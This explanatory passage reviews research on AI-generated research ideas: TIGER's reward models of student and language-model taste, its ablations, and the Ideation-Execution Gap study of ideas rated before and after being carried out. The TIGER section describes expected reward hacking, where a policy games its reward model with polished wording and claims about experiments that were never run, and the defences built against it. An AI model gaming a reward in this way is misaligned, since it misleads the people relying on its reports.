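Reward models predicted a student's preferences best when trained on that student's own ratings, but training on the other student's ratings worked nearly as well. Even this small advantage may be overstated, because Gu and colleagues used the same test requests to decide when to stop training each model. Training on language models' ratings was much less useful for predicting what the students liked. The reward model trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Haiku's with about 91 percent accuracy, and the one trained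 on Haiku's ratings predicted Gemini's about as well. The evidence is limited because there were only two human raters, but it suggests that a panel of three language models, like the one that judged Scientific Thinker, may offer much less than three independent opinions.

TIGER then trains an 8-billion-parameter policy to write ideas that one rater will like. Gu and colleagues expected the policy to exploit the reward model with polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims about experiments that nobody had run, so they added two defences. First, another language model rewrites each idea in plain, restrained language, and the reward model scores this version. Second, a quality judge gives the original idea 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities: faithfulness to the evidence, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is

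reward = taste score − Σ (4 − quality points)/4 − format penalty − length penalty

Suppose one idea has a taste score of 4.6 but presents an expected outcome as a finding. It gets 1 point for faithfulness and 3 for each of the other qualities, so its penalties add up to 1.75 and its reward is 2.85. A plainer idea with a taste score of 4.2 and 3 points for every quality, including faithfulness, has penalties of 1.25 and a slightly higher reward of 2.95.

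Taste scores based on a language model's ratings range from about 0 to 7, while those based on a student's range from about −2 to 2. The penalties are the same for both, so they carry more weight when a policy trains on a student's taste.

To see which parts helped, Gu and colleagues removed them one at a time from the policy trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's preferences. Terra then compared each reduced version with the full policy on 76 requests.

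| Part removed | Full version preferred | Reduced version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 | 7 |
| Taste score | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

The quality judge and the taste score each clearly made the ideas more appealing to Terra. The result for rewriting is inconclusive, since a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. The test may also understate the benefit of rewriting, because if Terra is swayed by polish, it will overrate the version that was free to learn it. More importantly, Gu and colleagues did not count how many ideas contained invented results, so the comparisons show which ideas Terra preferred but not how well either defence prevented invented results.

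The students also compared their own policies' ideas with GPT-4.1's. One preferred TIGER in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Either result could be due to chance, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

All of these tests measure opinions of ideas before anyone has carried them out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied how carrying out ideas affects such opinions. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics. Experts in language technology had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers did not know whether their idea came from an expert or the agent. They each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the datasets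 but not the proposed method.

Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. An earlier study had collected expert ratings of the same ideas before they were carried out. The table compares the two sets of ratings, both on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Human ideas, before → after | Model's ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
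| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Before execution, the model's ideas had significantly higher ratings than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution they had lower ratings on all four, but this difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. The ratings of the model's ideas did fall significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure.

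For individual ideas, too, ratings on paper correlated only weakly with ratings after execution in most cases. Among the model's ideas, those rated more exciting on paper even tended to be rated less exciting after execution. With such weak correlations, the ratings on paper barely count as a proxy by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition.

Si and colleagues looked for the reason in the reviews. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One called an idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". After execution, reviewers could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons with other methods, weak measurements and high computing requirements, which reviewers had mostly overlooked before execution.

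Poor execution is a less likely explanation. Reviewers rated both groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although the researchers spent less time on the model's ideas (94 hours against 113). In six projects, all based on the model's ideas, researchers replaced a costly human evaluation with an automatic one. Excluding these projects did not change the conclusions.

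Selection may have contributed to the gap. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. The model's ideas were the winners of a very large best-of-n selection, unlike the human ideas. If the ranking favoured ideas that look good on paper, as the reviewers' first ratings did, the winners would probably disappoint. Si and colleagues did not test unselected ideas from the same agent, so the size of this effect is unknown.

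The study covers only new ways of prompting language models, and today's models might propose ideas that hold up better. It still relies on reviewers' opinions, although the reviewers could now base these on results.

Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the outcomes of executed ideas. Scientific Judge and IdeaReward do this only in part, because their labels come largely from papers that report completed experiments, and an idea that fails completely rarely becomes a paper. Their training data therefore consists mainly of ideas that worked well enough to write up, with few examples of promising ideas that failed when tried. Automated experiments could supply those examples with less than 103 hours of a researcher's time, at least in fields where an agent can run the experiments.
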